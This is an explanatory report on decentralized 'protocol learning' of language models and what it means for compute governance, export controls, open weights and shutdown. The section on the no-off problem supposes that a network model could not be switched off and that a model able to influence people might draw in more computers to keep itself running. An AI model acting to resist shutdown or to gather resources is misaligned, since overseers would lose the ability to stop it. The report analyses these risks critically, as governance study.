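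*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that regulators must design compute rules to detect and prevent illicit distributed training. It recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters.

### Export controls

The case for export controls depends less on where chips are. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but does not reduce how much they need. A country with few advanced chips remains at a disadvantage, and the largest companies can also adopt any technique that makes scattered chips more useful. Pluralis-8B supports this argument. It needed about 1.6 times as much rated capacity as a single site for the same output, so decentralized training raises the demand for chips.

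Decentralized training widens the range of useful chips. American controls rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Since October 2023, the main control has applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, even if they are for gaming. By Nvidia's published speeds, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are both above that threshold, at about 5,300 and 6,700. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the 2023 rules also created a notification requirement for a few high-end gaming chips. Weaker gaming cards are below the threshold, and training methods that tolerate slow connections make them more valuable than they were when regulators set it. Kryś and colleagues suggest that controls could focus more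 on memory speed and the networking equipment inside each machine.

Until recently, American export controls largely did not cover the remote use of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through "grid or cloud computing" was not subject to the controls. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Grid computing means pooling machines that belong to many owners, so the old advice closely fits decentralized training.

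A rule in effect since 19 November 2026 narrows that freedom. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips if the parties know that a data center will use them to give certain companies access to a significant volume of compute. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers indirect access and changes of use after the original sale. Data centers that already provided such access have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license.

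"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The pool that trained Pluralis-8B had about 640,000 TPP, or 5% of the limit, and Covenant-72B's roughly 160 B200s had about half the limit. A network capable of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would have almost 70 times the limit. At Pluralis-8B's efficiency, a network at the limit could deliver about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, so the rule would begin to matter well before a run reached the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

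Whether the rule covers pooled computing depends partly on how the pool is set up. The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A protocol learning network does something very similar. If a Chinese company used rented servers in several other countries for a run above the limit, the rule would probably apply, and the companies operating those servers would need to know their customer. The rule fits home computers much less well, because it would be hard to call a gaming machine a data center.

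The rule is also hard to apply when participants share ownership. A Chinese company that joined such a network would be one contributor among hundreds. It would receive a share in the model but no right to run its own work on other people's chips. BIS could argue that the network was still providing compute "for" that company, but the argument gets weaker as the company's share gets smaller. BIS could use the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027, to say how the rule treats pools with many owners.

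Chinese contributors could face a separate obstacle. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some licensed chip sales to China only if the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. An owner who offered those chips to an open network would struggle to meet that condition.

The November rule removed the export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and which was never enforced. Export controls can still limit which chips a network uses and for whom, but the rule leaves no specific control on sending the resulting weights abroad.

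## Would protocol-trained models be open, and could anyone switch them off?

A finished protocol model would not be open in the usual sense, because nobody could download its weights. If no company ran an essential part of the network, no single party could switch the model off. Pluralis has not yet built such a model, and it could have stopped the Pluralis-8B run at any time.

### Why Pluralis wants models that nobody can copy

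Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, argues that open-weight AI depends on at least one very large company or state continuing to give away competitive models that are hugely expensive to train. Giving models away makes sense for a company that is behind and wants developers to adopt them, but Long expects any such company to want a return eventually. Growing use of private training data gives companies another reason to stop, because releasing the weights could expose them to legal claims.

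Long also doesn't expect falling prices to solve the problem. *A Third Path* compares AI to kerosene, whose price fell from 26 to 5 cents a gallon over thirty years while Standard Oil built a monopoly. Large technology companies already control the products through which most people would use AI, so models could become cheap and interchangeable without control of AI becoming less concentrated.

There are other ways to pay for open models. Grants supported BLOOM, a language model built by about 1,000 researchers, whose final training run took 117 days and cost about €3 million. Long objects that grant-makers then decide what gets trained, and that each grant pays for only one project. A network could instead pay contributors a fixed rate for their computing, but someone would have to raise the money first, and the contributors would have no stake in the model's quality.

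Long therefore proposes paying contributors in shares of the model, with larger shares for those who join early, when the risk of failure is greatest. The shares would be credentials, each good for one use of the model. When a user spent a credential, the network would issue a new one to the contributors, who could sell it. The credentials would lose their value if anyone obtained a full copy of the model, because a data center could run it more cheaply than scattered machines could.

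### How unextractable models work

Splitting a model among many machines does not fully protect it, because a participant might collect different parts over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2025) proposes changing the parts regularly so that parts from different times no longer work together.

A toy model has two weights, 2 and 3, held by different participants. It multiplies its input by both, so an input of 1 gives 6. The participants then pick a random number, say 5. One multiplies the first weight by 5 to get 10, and the other divides the second by 5 to get 0.6. The output is still 6, but anyone who combines the new 10 with the old 3 gets 30.

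In a real model, the weights are matrices, and a random invertible matrix *T* takes the place of the 5. "Invertible" means another matrix, *T*⁻¹, undoes its effect. If *V* is the last matrix of one stage and *U* is the first matrix of the next, the participants replace *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*. The whole model behaves as before because *VTT*⁻¹*U* = *VU*. Both sides then delete *T* and later repeat the process with a new one. Long and colleagues mainly use matrices that rotate or reflect the data without stretching it, because stretching makes rounding errors grow.

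In tests on two existing models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, 10,000 transforms changed perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable unless the system also kept a high-precision copy of the weights. With a transform every 30 seconds, the Llama model ran about 3% slower and needed 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more GPU memory. The training tests used three sizes of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Final losses were within 0.01 of those from ordinary training, though ordinary training took 1.6% less time.

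Someone who collected every part at different times would still have to retrain the model to make it work. In tests with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this took at least about 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch. Long's 2024 definition of a protocol model is stricter, requiring that the model cost more to extract than to train. If the 60% figure held for the $400 million run discussed earlier, extraction would cost about $240 million. That would deter almost every participant, though perhaps not a rival company, and a better reconstruction method could lower the cost.

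Long and colleagues ran all their tests as simulations on a single machine. Their security argument also assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the network.

Pluralis-8B does not appear to have had this protection. Avraham and colleagues describe unextractable models as an extension of protocol learning, and the detailed settings they list for the run include no transforms. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also differed. Long and colleagues developed their training method for optimizers that keep only a running average of past gradients, and tested it with Muon. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, which also tracks the squares of the gradients.

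Transforms would not have kept the model from Pluralis, because the company had machines in every stage at once and stored the checkpoints. The run was open to outside contributors, and Pluralis has published the code for Agora, but the company appears not to have released Pluralis-8B's weights.

### What would this mean for open-weight AI?

Long anticipates the objection that a model with hidden weights is not open source, and replies that an open training setup matters more for understanding a model's behavior. Anyone could see the code and the data, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part. But like customers of a closed model, users could not run the model on their own computers or adapt it without the network's agreement. The model also would not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. Long promises guaranteed public access, but access would depend on the price of a credential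 and on enough machines staying online. The main gain for users is that no single company could withdraw the model.

Other decentralized developers, including Prime Intellect, do publish their weights. If networks keep doing so, Epoch AI expects they could produce larger open models that trail the frontier, but not by much. So far, these models have been weak mainly because their developers had little compute. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute.

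Companies' open-weight models are far ahead of any trained on a decentralized network. In early December 2026, the best open-weight models were only some months behind the strongest closed ones. Covenant-72B, a decentralized model, scored about as well as a model Meta released in 2023.

Two years after Long's prediction, companies are still giving away strong models, and networks add little to what people can already download. But Kryś and colleagues think decentralized AI could become especially important for the spread of capabilities if those companies stop releasing weights.

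### Adapting existing models

Decentralized networks may have an effect sooner by improving existing models than by training new ones from scratch. An existing model already has most of the necessary ability, so contributors need far less compute to improve it.

Prime Intellect tried this with INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI knew of in late 2025. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at tasks to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. In this kind of training, nodes can use weights that are a few steps out of date, so they do not have to wait for the latest ones. The nodes generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

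It is less clear that INTELLECT-2's training helped. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the model seemed to perform worse than the one it started from, although the cause may have been a more general problem with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

Pluralis has since developed a way to adapt models that are split into stages. Subspace networks are hard to apply to a model that someone else has already trained, because they build in compression from the start. The newer method, described in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026), instead sends a random 5% of the activation values between stages. The sender and receiver calculate the same random selection, so they don't have to transmit which values it includes.

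On its own, this makes training very noisy. A separate copy of the pipeline therefore runs more slowly, using complete activations, and its gradients arrive 20 to 25 steps late. The main pipeline uses these gradients to filter its own updates, strengthening changes in the directions they support. The late gradients are still useful because fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, changes the weights slowly and in relatively few directions.

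Over connections limited to 200 Mbit/s, the compression method trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at 46,500 tokens per second, about 42 times the 1,100 reached without compression. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 37.2% on a programming test after compressed training and 38.4% after uncompressed training. The drop was larger on a test of questions about long stories, where the smaller model's score fell from 0.70 to 0.56.

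Ramasinghe and colleagues also trained the smaller model on 60 billion tokens of reasoning and instruction-following data. This used about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one-seventieth of the compute used to train Pluralis-8B. At the reported speed, this training would take 15 days on 64 GPUs.

A single rented server can already fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, so the method would be most useful for models too large for one server. Ramasinghe and colleagues leave open how well it performs at 70 billion parameters and above, and do not claim it works for pretraining. Adaptation also fits poorly with Pluralis's ownership plans, because if the starting model is public, contributors can own only the improvement, and a competitor can start from the same model.

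### The no-off problem

Long considers the no-off problem the most significant long-term risk of protocol learning. A company can cut the power to its servers, but a network of independent owners can keep a model running as long as the remaining machines can hold all of it. Shutting it down would require each owner to give up the income they earn when people use the model, and newcomers to turn down the chance to replace them. Long adds that a model able to influence people could attract more computers to the network.

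Stopping a dangerous model would probably be easier than Long suggests. Long says all participants would have to withdraw within a short time, but Pluralis Research explains that a pipeline stalls if every machine in any one stage becomes unreachable, though a network could move machines to a stage that was running short. Unextractable weights would also make recovery harder. An old backup of a lost stage would not fit the current versions of neighboring stages, so the network would have to restore every stage from the same moment.

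Better checks on contributions would make a network more reliable but could remove a way to stop dangerous training. Long describes a system in which contributors put down a deposit and lose it if a spot check finds false work. Cheaters would normally expect to lose money, but outsiders who thought a model was dangerous could accept the losses and disrupt its training with bad gradients. Efficient, near-perfect checks would prevent this, and Long thinks the only remaining option might then be physical, such as cutting communications. Even without such checks, bad gradients would not stop a finished model that people were already using.

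Kryś and colleagues worry that decentralized training could undermine proposals to preserve the option of shutting down powerful AI. Open-weight models already make shutdown harder, because anyone can keep a copy. But running them at scale takes specialized hardware, usually in data centers, where governments can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might train and run a model with no obvious place for governments to intervene.

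Early attempts to run large models this way were slow. Long reports that Petals, a collaborative network, ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens per second. A network of mostly rented servers, as Pluralis-8B's appeared to be, would also still depend on companies that governments have authority over.

The no-off problem did not arise with Pluralis-8B or Pluralis-13B, because both runs depended on machines or services that Pluralis could have turned off. It would arise only if Pluralis handed those functions over to the network, and Avraham and colleagues say their goal is a protocol with no central orchestration.

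### Would protocol learning make AI safer overall?

Long argues that protocol learning would reduce the overall risk from frontier AI despite the no-off problem, partly because training would be transparent. Companies keep their data and training methods secret, so users cannot tell whether someone has planted harmful behavior in a model. Long contends that a public training process removes this risk entirely.

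Pluralis-8B was unusually transparent because its code and dataset are public. But knowing how developers trained a model does not reveal everything it has learned, and contributors could still tamper with the training. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable unextractable weights, which would prevent some safety evaluations and content controls. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behavior, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements that outsiders can examine.

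Long argues that shared ownership would weaken the race between AI companies, because if a network can gather more compute than any company, developers will do better by cooperating than by competing. This depends on networks outgrowing the largest companies, which looks unlikely this decade on Epoch AI's estimates. Networks might also race one another, because Long wants contributors to choose the models they expect to earn the most. Owners whose income depended on use would have a financial reason to oppose safety restrictions, and Long accepts that those with more compute would have more influence. A more convincing benefit is that individuals and smaller countries could own part of a model they could not afford to train alone.

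The case for protocol models is stronger on malicious fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, whereas Long expects changes to a protocol model to need the agreement of many participants. If extraction is as expensive as the tests suggest, this is an advantage over releasing the weights. But it would not affect the open-weight models already in circulation, which networks are becoming able to adapt. Nor is it an advantage over a closed model, whose developer can also refuse harmful changes. The developer can also withdraw a closed model if it proves dangerous, whereas the owners of a protocol model might be unable to withdraw theirs.
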